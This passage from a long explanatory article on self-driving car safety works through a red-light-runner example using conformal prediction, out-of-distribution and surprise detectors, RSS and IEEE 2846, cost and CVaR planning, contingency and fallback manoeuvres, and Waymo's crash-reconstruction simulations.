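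For example, developers take 199 recorded approaches that the predictor did not train on. For each one, they measure the distance between the car's forecast position two seconds ahead and its real position. The 190th smallest of these errors is 2.5 m. On the road, the system draws a circle with a 2.5 m radius around each forecast position, and the car will end up inside it 95% of the time.

If the new approach comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. In 190 of those places, it is no larger than the 190th smallest of the old errors, so the probability of this is 190 / 200, or 95%. For n past errors and an allowed miss rate α, developers use the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

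The method works with any predictor, but a bad one will need larger circles. *Compact Conformal Subgraphs* (2026) states the main condition, exchangeability, which means that the old and new examples could swap places without changing the statistics. Ten forecasts from the same second of driving don't meet this condition, because their errors will be nearly identical. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore treats each whole drive as one example and uses the worst error in it, so 199 examples would require 199 drives.

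The 95% is also an average over all the sets of past errors that developers might have collected. With 199 errors, the true coverage from a particular set will usually be between 92% and 98%. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on the nuScenes recordings, with 1,000 past errors and a target of 90%. The standard method met the target on average, but too many individual sets gave coverage below it. Stricter versions corrected this by aiming above 90%.

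Conformal prediction has otherwise worked as intended on driving data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), it brought the coverage of both ensemble and dropout forecasts close to the 95% target. Conformal prediction can also produce sets of labels, such as "waiting or crossing" for a pedestrian. Manas and colleagues describe a system that makes these sets up to 80% smaller by removing labels that contradict each other, while keeping the coverage guarantee.

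### A guarantee that can miss every rule-breaker

A 95% region may miss 50 approaches in every 1,000. If one driver in 1,000 runs the red light, the region can miss all such drivers and still meet its guarantee.

This is likely to happen in the red-light example. Suppose that at 1.39 s the predictor forecasts a steady stop. Under that forecast, the car will be 0.9 m short of its stop line two seconds later, and the 2.5 m circle around that position will extend 1.6 m past the line. If the driver doesn't brake, the car will actually be 10.9 m past the line.

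Raising the target to 99.9% does not solve the problem. That target requires at least 999 past errors, and with exactly 999 the radius equals the largest error. As before, a sample of this size has a 37% chance of containing no red-light runner, and then the circle will probably still be too small. If the sample does contain one, the circle may grow to more than 10 m for every car, and the ego vehicle will seldom find a clear path through a junction.

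Developers could instead calculate separate regions for different situations, as *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does. The coverage of its regions was very close to the target at every level tested. A separate region would help for cars that are 19 m from the line at 15 m/s and not braking, since the system can observe all of these conditions. It would not help for rule-breakers as a group, because the system can't identify them in advance.

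With the invented figures used earlier for Bayes' rule, 595 cars in 100,000 approaches meet these conditions, and 95 of them run the light. A 95% region can miss only about 30 of the 595, so it must include at least 65 of the 95 violations. The drawback is that developers would have to record 100,000 approaches to find those 595 cars.

Adaptive versions of conformal prediction deal with changing conditions, such as snow or a new city, by adjusting the allowed miss rate after each forecast:

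new α = old α + γ × (0.05 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside. With γ = 0.01, each hit raises α by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0095. The two balance when one forecast in 20 misses. Over a long drive the miss rate therefore settles near 5%, even if the traffic no longer resembles the original data.

This corrects the long-run average but does little about rare violations. After missing a red-light runner, the system lowers α from 5% to 4.05%. With 199 past errors, it now uses the 192nd smallest error instead of the 190th. The circle grows only slightly, so the next red-light runner will probably be outside it too.

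### The open category problem

An object recogniser normally has to choose from a fixed list of categories, which is why the loose trailer in the first section was labelled a "truck". Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, calls this the open category problem in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, an interview by Creighton (2018). He proposes an anomaly detector that scores how unusual each object looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The car might then slow down and pull over.

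The threshold is hard to set because nobody has examples of every novel object. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) showed how to set it without labelling any novel objects. Their method needs a collection that contains only known categories, an unlabelled collection that also includes some novel objects, and an estimate of the share of that second collection that is novel.

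Suppose the second collection has 1,000 objects, 100 of them novel. At a certain threshold, 10% of the objects in the first collection trigger an alarm, so about 90 of the 900 known objects in the second collection should trigger one too. If 185 objects in the second collection trigger an alarm, subtracting those 90 shows that the detector has found about 95 of the 100 novel objects, although nobody knows which of the 185 they are.

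With enough data, the method can guarantee a chosen detection rate with high probability. Dietterich gave 99% as an example. The guarantee holds only if the estimated share of novel objects is at least as high as the true share. Overestimating the share preserves the guarantee but increases false alarms. When Liu and colleagues raised the estimate by up to one percentage point, detection improved by 1 to 5 points, but false alarms rose by 1 to 34 points.

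Rare objects also require enormous collections. The published formula requires about 32 million objects in each collection for 99% detection with 95% confidence if 10% of the second collection is novel, and about 350 billion if only 0.1% is novel. Both figures allow half of the 1% miss rate for sampling error. The formula is very cautious. In one experiment with artificial data, 10,000 objects with 10% novel gave 97.5% detection against a target of 98%.

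False alarms depend mainly on how different the novel objects look from familiar ones. Liu and colleagues set a detection target of 95% and found false-alarm rates of 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets, which included satellite images and handwritten characters but no traffic. Even a rate of 3.6% would mean many false alarms for a car that passes hundreds of objects an hour.

The guarantee also holds only if future novel objects come from the same mix as those in the second collection, so it does not cover a new type of vehicle that appears on the roads next year. The car in the red-light example is an ordinary car, so a detector of unusual objects is unlikely to flag it.

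### Measures of surprise

A detector can look for unusual behaviour by comparing what a driver does with what the predictor expected. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström tested four measures of this kind at Waymo in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023).

The simplest is surprisal, which is the same quantity as the log loss used in training. Its drawback is that even the most likely outcome has some surprisal. If a car is equally likely to go left or right at a fork, either choice scores 0.69 nats. The researchers' own alternative, Residual Information, compares the outcome with the most likely one:

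Residual Information = log(highest probability / probability of what happened).

Either turn at the fork now scores zero, and running a red light scores 6.9 nats if the predictor gave it a probability of one in 1,000.

Both measures can be calculated only after the outcome is known. In the road tests, they compared a car's position with a forecast made one second earlier. At 1.39 s in the example, a car that was forecast to brake steadily over the previous second is only about 1.6 m ahead of its forecast position. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 m, the Residual Information is about 1.4 nats, which is a weak warning.

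The other two measures compare an old forecast with a new one for the same future moment, so they can react to hard braking before the car's position has changed much. Bayesian surprise measures the whole change between the forecasts. Antithesis, also new, counts only outcomes that were previously unexpected and have become more likely. The table shows both measures for three changes in a forecast, including the two red-light estimates from the previous section.

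| Change in the forecast | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn at a fork, from 50% to 99% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Running the light, from 0.1% to 16% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Running the light, from 0.001% to 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Antithesis clearly distinguishes an ordinary turn from a likely violation, while Bayesian surprise barely does. The last row shows that both measures give the weakest warning where it would be most useful. A predictor that greatly underestimates violations changes its forecast very little when given the same evidence.

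Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two real events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a right turn. All four measures are meant to peak at the surprising moment. At other times, Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise was. Two events are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The researchers also note that a system must ignore surprises that don't affect its own driving, such as a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road.

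*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) chooses test scenes by estimating how much other drivers' paths would change if, for example, one vehicle suddenly braked. This method can find scenes where a violation would matter even if nobody in the recording committed one.

### False alarms on driving data

Guo and Su ran the most detailed recent tests, monitoring a predictor's errors over time. Their detectors build on CUSUM, a method that keeps a running total. Errors that look typical of unfamiliar driving raise the total, and ordinary errors lower it, though never below zero. The system raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

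Prediction errors also rise in familiar but complicated traffic, so a single error threshold is either too sensitive in the city or too slow on the motorway. Guo and Su (2025) found that the share of forecasts in a high-error state ranged from 6% to 42%, depending on the predictor and the data. The number and speed of nearby vehicles did not reliably indicate when the state would change, so the researchers inferred the state from the errors themselves and gave each state its own threshold.

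*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) compares the pattern of successive prediction errors with the pattern in familiar driving. The table shows each detector's false-alarm rate when it is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases.

| Detector | Motorway (NGSIM) | City (nuScenes) | Dense city (ApolloScape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that scores single moments | 57% | 65% | 73% |
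| CUSUM with a threshold for each state (2025) | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| Pattern of successive errors (2026) | 24% | 31% | 39% |

The new detector is clearly better, but a car can't pull over every time it raises an alarm. If the 24% false-alarm rate applied to approaches at the red light, where one driver in 1,000 commits a violation, the system would raise about 250 false alarms for every real one.

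The detectors may also be too slow. The 2025 version took 8 to 12 time steps to raise an alarm, depending on how much information it had about the errors to expect in unfamiliar driving. At ten steps per second, that is 0.8 to 1.2 s, most of the time available in the example. This delay is measured from when the errors change, and the error of a three-second forecast can't be fully known until three seconds have passed. A system could check just the first half second of each forecast, but a car that fails to brake has hardly left its expected path by then.

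These tests also don't include real violations. To create unfamiliar driving, Guo and Su shifted recorded paths by up to 1 m in ways that mislead the predictor. In the 2026 tests, shifts averaging 0.5 m raised the average forecast error from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. They intend the shifts to represent hazards such as snow-covered roads and emergency vehicles cutting in, but the shifts don't reproduce a driver running a red light at a steady speed in the middle of the lane.

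The shortage of recorded violations also affects *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which used simulators and a small model car to check whether predicted chances of staying safe are calibrated.

### When all the models agree

The main objection to these methods is that a model can be confident and wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a basic flaw in most detectors, which small improvements won't fix. A network trained to tell cars from trucks learns only the features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of the truck's features, the network may confidently call it a truck. Its confidence reflects the choice between its known labels and is weak evidence that any of them fits.

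One study tested 14 image-recognition networks, with detection thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. Detectors based on the networks' confidence missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. Methods that measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images had similar trouble. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much like cats, and the distance measure did barely better than chance at telling dogs from familiar images.

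The same objection applies to ensembles. As training data grows, the networks agree more closely on all inputs, including those unlike any in the data. With unlimited data their disagreement would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a small experiment with a related method, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the amount of familiar data increased. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that Dietterich's team had seen a similar effect with conformal prediction. The method worked very well on known categories, but with more training data, one type of model became very confident that novel objects belonged to those categories.

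Adding an "anything else" category helps only if the training examples resemble what the system will later meet, which Li and colleagues say is unrealistic for self-driving. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of odd images improved detection on most of their tests, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, such as noisy ones. A car trained this way might become less reliable at recognising a pedestrian in the rain, even if it got better at noticing a loose trailer.

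These experiments used images and text, whereas a predictor that follows movement over time has more information. Filos and colleagues also show that disagreement can be useful on unfamiliar roads. But the objection still fully applies to the red-light example, because almost everything in the scene is familiar. Cars approach red lights at 15 m/s all the time, and at 40 m from the line many drivers have not yet braked.

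Suppose developers train five networks, each on a different random sample of recordings that contain no red-light runners. All five can learn that cars stop at red lights and may then forecast a stop with near certainty. If they do, their forecasts barely differ, so the system has no warning to pass to the planner.

A much simpler alarm would do better here. The system could calculate how hard the crossing car must brake to stop at its line, and raise an alarm if that reaches 5.9 m/s² while the car is still not braking. With the same invented figures, this alarm would catch 95 of every 100 red-light runners and give about five false alarms for each real one. But like the driver models in the previous section, it covers only behaviour that somebody anticipated.

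## Choosing a manoeuvre when the other driver may not obey

At 1.39 s in the red-light example, there is a 16% chance that the crossing car will run the light, and the ego vehicle must brake at once or lose its chance to stop before the conflict area. The planner needs a way to turn that estimate into a manoeuvre. It could guard against a fixed amount of misbehaviour by other drivers, however likely it is. It could compare the average penalties for braking and carrying on. Or it could slow down slightly beforehand to delay the decision until the other driver's intention is clearer.

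### A following distance with assumptions built in

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known method based on fixed assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a mathematical proof of safety because road testing would take too long. Their target was one fatal accident per billion hours, a thousandth of the human rate. They calculated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate this, and start again after every change to its planning software.

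For a car following another, RSS uses the same formula as the one for the German distance rule, except that the rear car may also accelerate while it responds. The safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B),

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a while responding, and then brakes at b or more. B is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

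Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43 m.

The 25 m is the distance the front car covers while braking. If it stopped instantly, for instance by hitting a fallen tree, the rear car would need 68 m. RSS doesn't require a gap that long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally if drivers always treated the car ahead as if it were standing still.

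If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for following traffic with a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs. When several cars are nearby, the ego vehicle calculates a limit for each one and obeys the strictest.

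The proof does not cover a front car that breaks the assumptions, but the formula leaves some margin because its assumptions about the rear car are also pessimistic. A rear car that keeps a steady speed while responding and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 43.3 m, so the 43 m gap would be almost enough even if the front car stopped instantly.

### Right of way at the red light

One principle of RSS is that "right of way is given, not taken". A green light gives the ego vehicle priority, but if another car is stuck in the junction and there is room to brake, the ego vehicle must brake.

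When two vehicles approach a junction, RSS treats the situation as safe, roughly speaking, while at least one of them could still stop short of the other's path, under the same pessimistic assumptions about response and braking as before. Once neither could stop, the required response depends on which one remained able to stop for longer. If it was the car facing the red light, that car must brake and the ego vehicle may carry on. If it was the ego vehicle, both must brake. Another rule requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash when the other driver doesn't respond as they should, if it can do so without causing another crash.

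With a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s² for both vehicles, these rules would make the ego vehicle brake at about 0.7 s, halfway to the last moment it could still stop. That is early enough, but the ego vehicle would also brake for many drivers who were going to stop anyway. By the invented figures used earlier for Bayes' rule, between 4% and 25% of drivers who stop are not yet braking at that point.

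Now suppose RSS assumes the crossing car brakes at 8 m/s². It then treats that car as able to stop until at least 1.0 s and allows its driver another 0.5 s to respond. The ego vehicle may continue until at least 1.5 s, when it can no longer stop before the conflict area. Whether RSS prevents this crash therefore depends far more on a braking value chosen in advance for all drivers than on how this driver behaves.

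### IEEE 2846 and foreseeable behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, since they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. The closest thing to an agreed list of assumptions is IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in April 2022. A 2025 amendment covers lane changes and more types of road user. For a set of driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions a safety model must include about other people's "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines such behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

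Running a red light would seem to meet that definition, since researchers have measured how often it happens. But the standard deals with quantities such as speed, acceleration and braking, and *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers. The standard's IEEE working group also excludes errors in perception and prediction, and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no procedure for testing conformity and does not prescribe what the ego vehicle should do. Two vehicles could both conform and still be unsafe together.

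Developers also need values for the assumptions, and ordinary recordings are a poor source. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone footage from a German university campus, taking the largest value they observed as the limit of foreseeable behaviour. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the front vehicle never braked harder than 2.0 m/s².

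If the front car's maximum braking is set to 2 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the RSS formula gives a negative result, so it would require no gap. The formula isn't valid for this case, because its proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Cars can brake much harder than 2 m/s², but nobody on the campus had reason to in those three hours. A limit taken from such recordings, like a predictor trained on them, doesn't account for behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

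### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

RSS guarantees that a vehicle will never cause a crash, but the vehicle may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a motorway, which can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. It notes that a related method, which calculates everywhere other road users could go, leaves out movements for which they alone would be to blame. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, makes clear that RSS guarantees roads free of crashes only if everybody follows it.

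The gap between the two promises is easiest to see with pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it still has a safe stopping distance, but it is not responsible if they step out later and it hits them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", whereas a careful human driver who saw a child at the kerb would slow down.

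Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, objects to this way of thinking. In *The AV Blame Game* (2022), a blog post, he argues that assigning blame doesn't make roads safer and that companies mostly use it to avoid fixing a safety problem. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he adds that "no fatal crashes" and "no at-fault fatal crashes" are quite different claims. Mobileye denies that it designed RSS to protect manufacturers from liability. In *paving the way toward safer roads for all*, it describes RSS as a formal version of human common sense about safe and reckless driving.

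I think the criticism is fair for some situations and not for others.

RSS requires the ego vehicle to avoid a crash that would be somebody else's fault, so a red-light runner gets some protection. But this duty does not apply when avoiding one crash would cause another. Censi and colleagues say that a rulebook that ranks at-fault collisions as worse than others fully captures the idea of RSS. RSS therefore shares that rulebook's weakness, which is that it does not account for which of the two crashes would hurt more people.

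### The price of a crash and the price of a stop

A planner can instead compare the average penalty for each manoeuvre. Suppose a hard stop carries a penalty of 1 point, whether or not it was necessary, and a crash carries 50. If braking always prevents the crash, its average penalty is 1 point, while the average for carrying on is 50 × p, where p is the probability that the other driver fails to give way. Braking has the lower average penalty when p is above 1/50, or 2%.

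Ermon's warning, which Davey reports, was about a system that estimates a probability as 0.01 when it is really 0.1. With these costs, carrying on costs an average of 5 points at 0.1, so the planner should brake, but only half a point at 0.01, so it should carry on. A planner that mistakes 0.1 for 0.01 carries on and loses an average of 4 points compared with braking. If it mistakes 0.01 for 0.1, it brakes and loses only half a point, so it is better for a predictor to overestimate the probability than to underestimate it.

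The table applies the same costs to the red-light example, with one driver in 1,000 running the light. The last column assumes the ego vehicle brakes for every car that isn't braking at that time.

| Time | Probability of a violation | Average cost of carrying on | Needless stops per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | 0.4% | 0.2 | 263 |
| 1.00 s | 2.3% | 1.2 | 42 |
| 1.39 s | 16% | 8.0 | 5 |

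Braking at 1.00 s loses slightly fewer points than carrying on through the junction. But the ego vehicle can also wait until 1.39 s, when only about 15% of the cars that weren't braking at 1.00 s still aren't braking. Stopping only for those cars loses an average of 0.15 points and prevents just as many crashes as braking at 1.00 s. A planner that compares only "brake now" with "never brake" misses this option, which is the best of the three, although waiting until the last moment leaves no margin for a slow response or a wet road.

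If the predictor estimates that only one driver in 100,000 runs the light, the planner calculates a penalty of just 0.1 points for carrying on at 1.39 s and doesn't brake in time. The crash penalty of 50 points keeps the arithmetic simple but is probably far too low, since a side impact at city speeds can kill. If it were raised to about 530, the planner would brake at 1.39 s even with the wrong estimate.

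Developers can also infer from human driving how much weight to give each criterion. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller simulate many possible futures for each manoeuvre, then score the manoeuvre on risk, usefulness, comfort and politeness. They set the weights so that the choices of recorded human drivers score highest. This produced more human-like driving in simulation. But recordings of uneventful traffic contain little information about how much people would give up to avoid a crash, so they also build their manoeuvres on an extended version of RSS.

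### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A manoeuvre with a good average outcome can still carry a small chance of disaster, so some planners use a risk measure that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several planners that use CVaR.

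Suppose the other driver has a 1% chance of breaking the rules, and the planner minimises CVaR, the average penalty over the worst 5% of outcomes. If the ego vehicle carries on, that 5% consists of the 1% in which it crashes, with a penalty of 50 points, and another 4% in which nothing happens. The CVaR is (0.01 × 50 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 10 points. A hard stop has a penalty of 1 point in every outcome, so its CVaR is 1 and the planner brakes. A planner that minimised the average over all outcomes would carry on, because that average is 0.5 points for carrying on and 1 point for stopping.

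In this simple case, CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the penalty for a crash by 20, and it lowers the threshold for braking from 2% to 0.1%. The planner with the wrong estimate would now brake at 1.39 s. But a planner with the right estimate, if it didn't consider waiting, would brake at 0.50 s, when a quarter of the drivers who will stop haven't yet started to. CVaR also still depends on the predicted probability of a violation. If the predictor puts it at one in a million, the worst 5% of outcomes are almost all safe.

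### Slowing slightly and deciding later

A contingency plan starts with one action that suits every likely future, then branches according to what happens. In the red-light example, the ego vehicle could slow slightly as the crossing car approaches. If that car starts to brake, the ego vehicle returns to its normal speed; otherwise, the ego vehicle brakes hard.

Slowing early gives the ego vehicle more time to find out which branch it needs. The table shows how late it can begin braking at 6 m/s² and still stop before the conflict area, given the usual 0.3 s delay before braking takes effect.

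| Early slowing | Last chance to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39 s |
| 1 m/s² from 0.50 s | 1.61 s |
| 1 m/s² from 0 s | 1.78 s |
| 2 m/s² from 0.50 s | 2.00 s |

Either of the last two plans lets the ego vehicle wait until 1.73 s, when the violation becomes physically certain, whereas it would have to decide sooner without early slowing. If the crossing car stops after all, the ego vehicle has lost about 0.2 s by the time it is back at full speed. That delay is very small compared with a hard stop, so slowing early is worthwhile even if many of the drivers turn out to be law-abiding.

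Zheng and colleagues contrast contingency planning with reactive planning, which changes its plan only after the system detects the hazard and so cannot prevent a crash that is already unavoidable by then. They describe contingency planning as an optimisation over a tree of possible futures. The planner chooses actions for every branch under two main constraints. The actions must be the same on any two branches until the system could tell those futures apart, and the ego vehicle must stay safe on every branch.

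The second constraint matters a great deal for rare violations. In this formulation, a branch's probability affects how much its comfort and delay count, but not whether it has to be safe. If the tree includes a branch for red-light running, a hundredfold error in that branch's probability would therefore do much less harm than in the cost calculation.

Developers still have to decide when a prediction is certain enough for the planner to ignore the alternative. As an illustration, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system might treat a cut-in as certain, or as ruled out, once its probability passes 95%. That threshold would fail at the red light, because the predictor gives the crossing car a 99.9% chance of stopping before the car has done anything unusual, and the planner would drop the violation branch at the start. For rare violations, the threshold has to be far stricter, or the planner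 has to wait for physical evidence such as braking.

### What recent contingency planners can do

Computation used to be a serious obstacle. With two possible reactions at each of ten steps, one other driver produces 1,024 branches. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) limits this number by branching only in the first few steps and then following each branch without further splits. Three steps of branching would give eight futures instead of 1,024. Zheng and colleagues report that some recent planners need only tens of milliseconds, even in dense traffic with hidden road users, and that researchers have run them both in simulation and on real vehicles. Larger trees still require pruning, and a planner that prunes the least likely branches may first remove the one in which the other driver runs a red light.

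CoPlanner (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is a learned contingency planner that generates several short movements for all the vehicles in a scene and discards those that fail a safety check. It then generates a range of longer continuations for each remaining movement and chooses the path for the ego vehicle with the best average result across them. If no short movement passes the check, the car makes an emergency stop. In closed-loop tests on nuPlan's Val14 and Test14 scenes, CoPlanner outperformed earlier planners, especially in safety and comfort.

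Those results are weak evidence of how CoPlanner handles violations, since most Val14 scenes are routine. CoPlanner also gives every generated future the same weight, so a violation affects the choice of manoeuvre only if the model generates it. A model that has learned that cars stop at red lights will rarely generate one that doesn't. Zheng and colleagues add that CoPlanner branches at a fixed time and can't guarantee that a safe continuation will always exist.

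A planner for blocked views by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), described by Zheng and colleagues, comes closer to what the red-light example requires. It calculates everywhere a hidden road user could be and guarantees that the car can brake if one appears, without driving as if one were always there. A planner could likewise leave room for a driver who might run the light.

Other planners use game theory and model each driver as pursuing their own goals. This works for negotiations such as merging, where each driver responds to the other. It is less suitable for a driver who hasn't noticed the light or the ego vehicle, because such a driver isn't responding to either.

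### Fallback manoeuvres

All these methods can run out of good options or meet a situation that none of their branches includes. The vehicle then needs a fallback manoeuvre, a safe action prepared for when its normal plan is unreliable. The usual aim is a "minimal risk condition", such as standing still on the hard shoulder. Some systems carry out a plan only after checking that a safe stop will still be possible when the plan ends. According to Zheng and colleagues, however, the proof that such a stop will always exist often assumes that other drivers obey the traffic rules. If they don't, the fallback manoeuvre could itself lead to a collision.

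A fallback doesn't have to be a stop. BehaviorBench's hybrid planner, for example, switches to a self-play policy when all its normal candidates fail.

Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, may help with events that nobody planned for. Zheng and colleagues describe a system by Sinha and colleagues (2024) in which a fast test flags unusual scenes and a slower language model selects a response. While the language model runs, a branching planner keeps several fallback paths open. This system could help with the loose trailer from the first section if the trailer is far enough away. In the red-light example, the car probably couldn't wait for the language model's output.

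Creighton reports that Dietterich's general advice for situations a system doesn't understand is to remove energy. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 14 m/s to 12 m/s removes 27% of it. A crash at the lower speed does less damage, whatever its cause. Dietterich also describes a backup system that slowed Google's car and pulled it over if the computers lost power.

But he warns that braking can be the wrong response on ice or when other cars are close behind. If ice limits braking to 1.5 m/s², the ego vehicle in the example needs about 70 m to stop and has only 40 m. It would have to approach the junction more slowly to be able to stop in time.

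The car behind can be just as much of a problem. Suppose it follows the ego vehicle at 14 m/s with a gap of 10 m, and its driver takes 1 s to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the following car hits the ego vehicle with a speed difference of 6 m/s. If the ego vehicle starts braking at 0.50 s instead, it needs only 3.4 m/s² to stop before the conflict area, and the driver behind can stop without hitting it.

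The risk of being hit from behind also raises the threshold for braking. If 1% of hard stops cause a rear-end collision, and the penalty for such a collision is 20 points, the expected penalty for stopping rises from 1 to 1.2 points and the threshold from a 2% to a 2.4% chance of a violation. If the car behind is so close that half of all hard stops end in a collision, the expected penalty is 11 points and the threshold is 22%, so the 16% chance of a violation at 1.39 s would no longer justify braking.

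Where the vehicle stops matters too. An ego vehicle that brakes at 1.73 s without slowing earlier stops 4.7 m inside the conflict area, where other traffic may hit it.

### The cost of caution

Stopping can also harm people outside the immediate scene. Koopman and Widen (2024) discuss the many reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency services in San Francisco. Often the vehicle had stopped because it couldn't handle a situation safely, and so blocked the road. Koopman (2024) counts 74 robotaxi incidents involving the city's fire department, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a poor district. A planner that evaluates only its own crash risk will rate such a stop as a success.

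Caution can also stop a vehicle from moving at all, which researchers call the "frozen robot" problem. A planner that assumes the worst of everybody nearby may find every path unsafe and stay where it is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the milder example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else will have to slow down, and so may never change lanes in dense traffic.

Wang and colleagues measured how much time human drivers leave when they cross ahead of a driver with priority. In 4,057 recorded crossings at junctions without traffic lights, 81% of drivers would have cleared the conflict area at least half a second before the driver with priority could reach it, and 62% at least a full second before. A self-driving car that required a full second would reject gaps that more than a third of these drivers accepted. Wang and colleagues require half a second. If a blocked view would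 otherwise make their car wait forever, it edges forward at about 1 m/s until it can see.

Other drivers may also learn to exploit a car that always yields. In the earlier example of two cars at an unmarked junction, going first was the better choice if the other car waited more than 79% of the time, so a driver who recognises a car that always waits can go first. RSS doesn't prevent this, because its duty to avoid crashes applies even when the other driver has deliberately taken the ego vehicle's priority.

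This makes caution partly self-defeating. Suppose drivers at the red light learn that self-driving cars always brake for them, and the share who run it doubles to two in 1,000. The same evidence at 1.39 s then implies a 28% chance of a violation instead of 16%, which gives the cars more reason to brake. A planner that considers each encounter separately misses this effect, because yielding is the right choice in each one.

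A self-driving car can insist on its turn most safely at low speed. At 1 m/s it can stop within half a metre, so it can edge into a junction to signal that it is about to go, and still stop if the other driver doesn't give way. At 14 m/s, insisting would be reckless, and it would have no effect on a driver who hasn't noticed the traffic light.

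## Results on public roads

Most of the evidence from public roads concerns Waymo, the only US operator for which outside researchers can calculate a crash rate. Its cars have a good record around drivers who break the rules. The cars' best-known failures of 2026 happened at closed lanes, behind a police roadblock and in front of officers directing traffic, where the usual rules no longer applied.

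### Replaying fatal crashes

By 2021, Waymo's cars had driven too few miles for its researchers to compare fatal crash rates, so they tested the system on past crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used police records to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's system in simulation. They left out roads with speed limits above 45 mph and did not replace motorcyclists or the drivers of heavy vehicles. This left 72 crashes, which gave 91 simulations because in some crashes they could replace either driver. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

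In 52 simulations, the system took the place of the driver who had started the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes by driving normally, for example by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a gap before turning. These results show the benefit of obeying the rules, but they don't measure how well the system copes with drivers who break them.

In the other 39 simulations, the system replaced the driver who had to respond.

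| Type of crash | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hit from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

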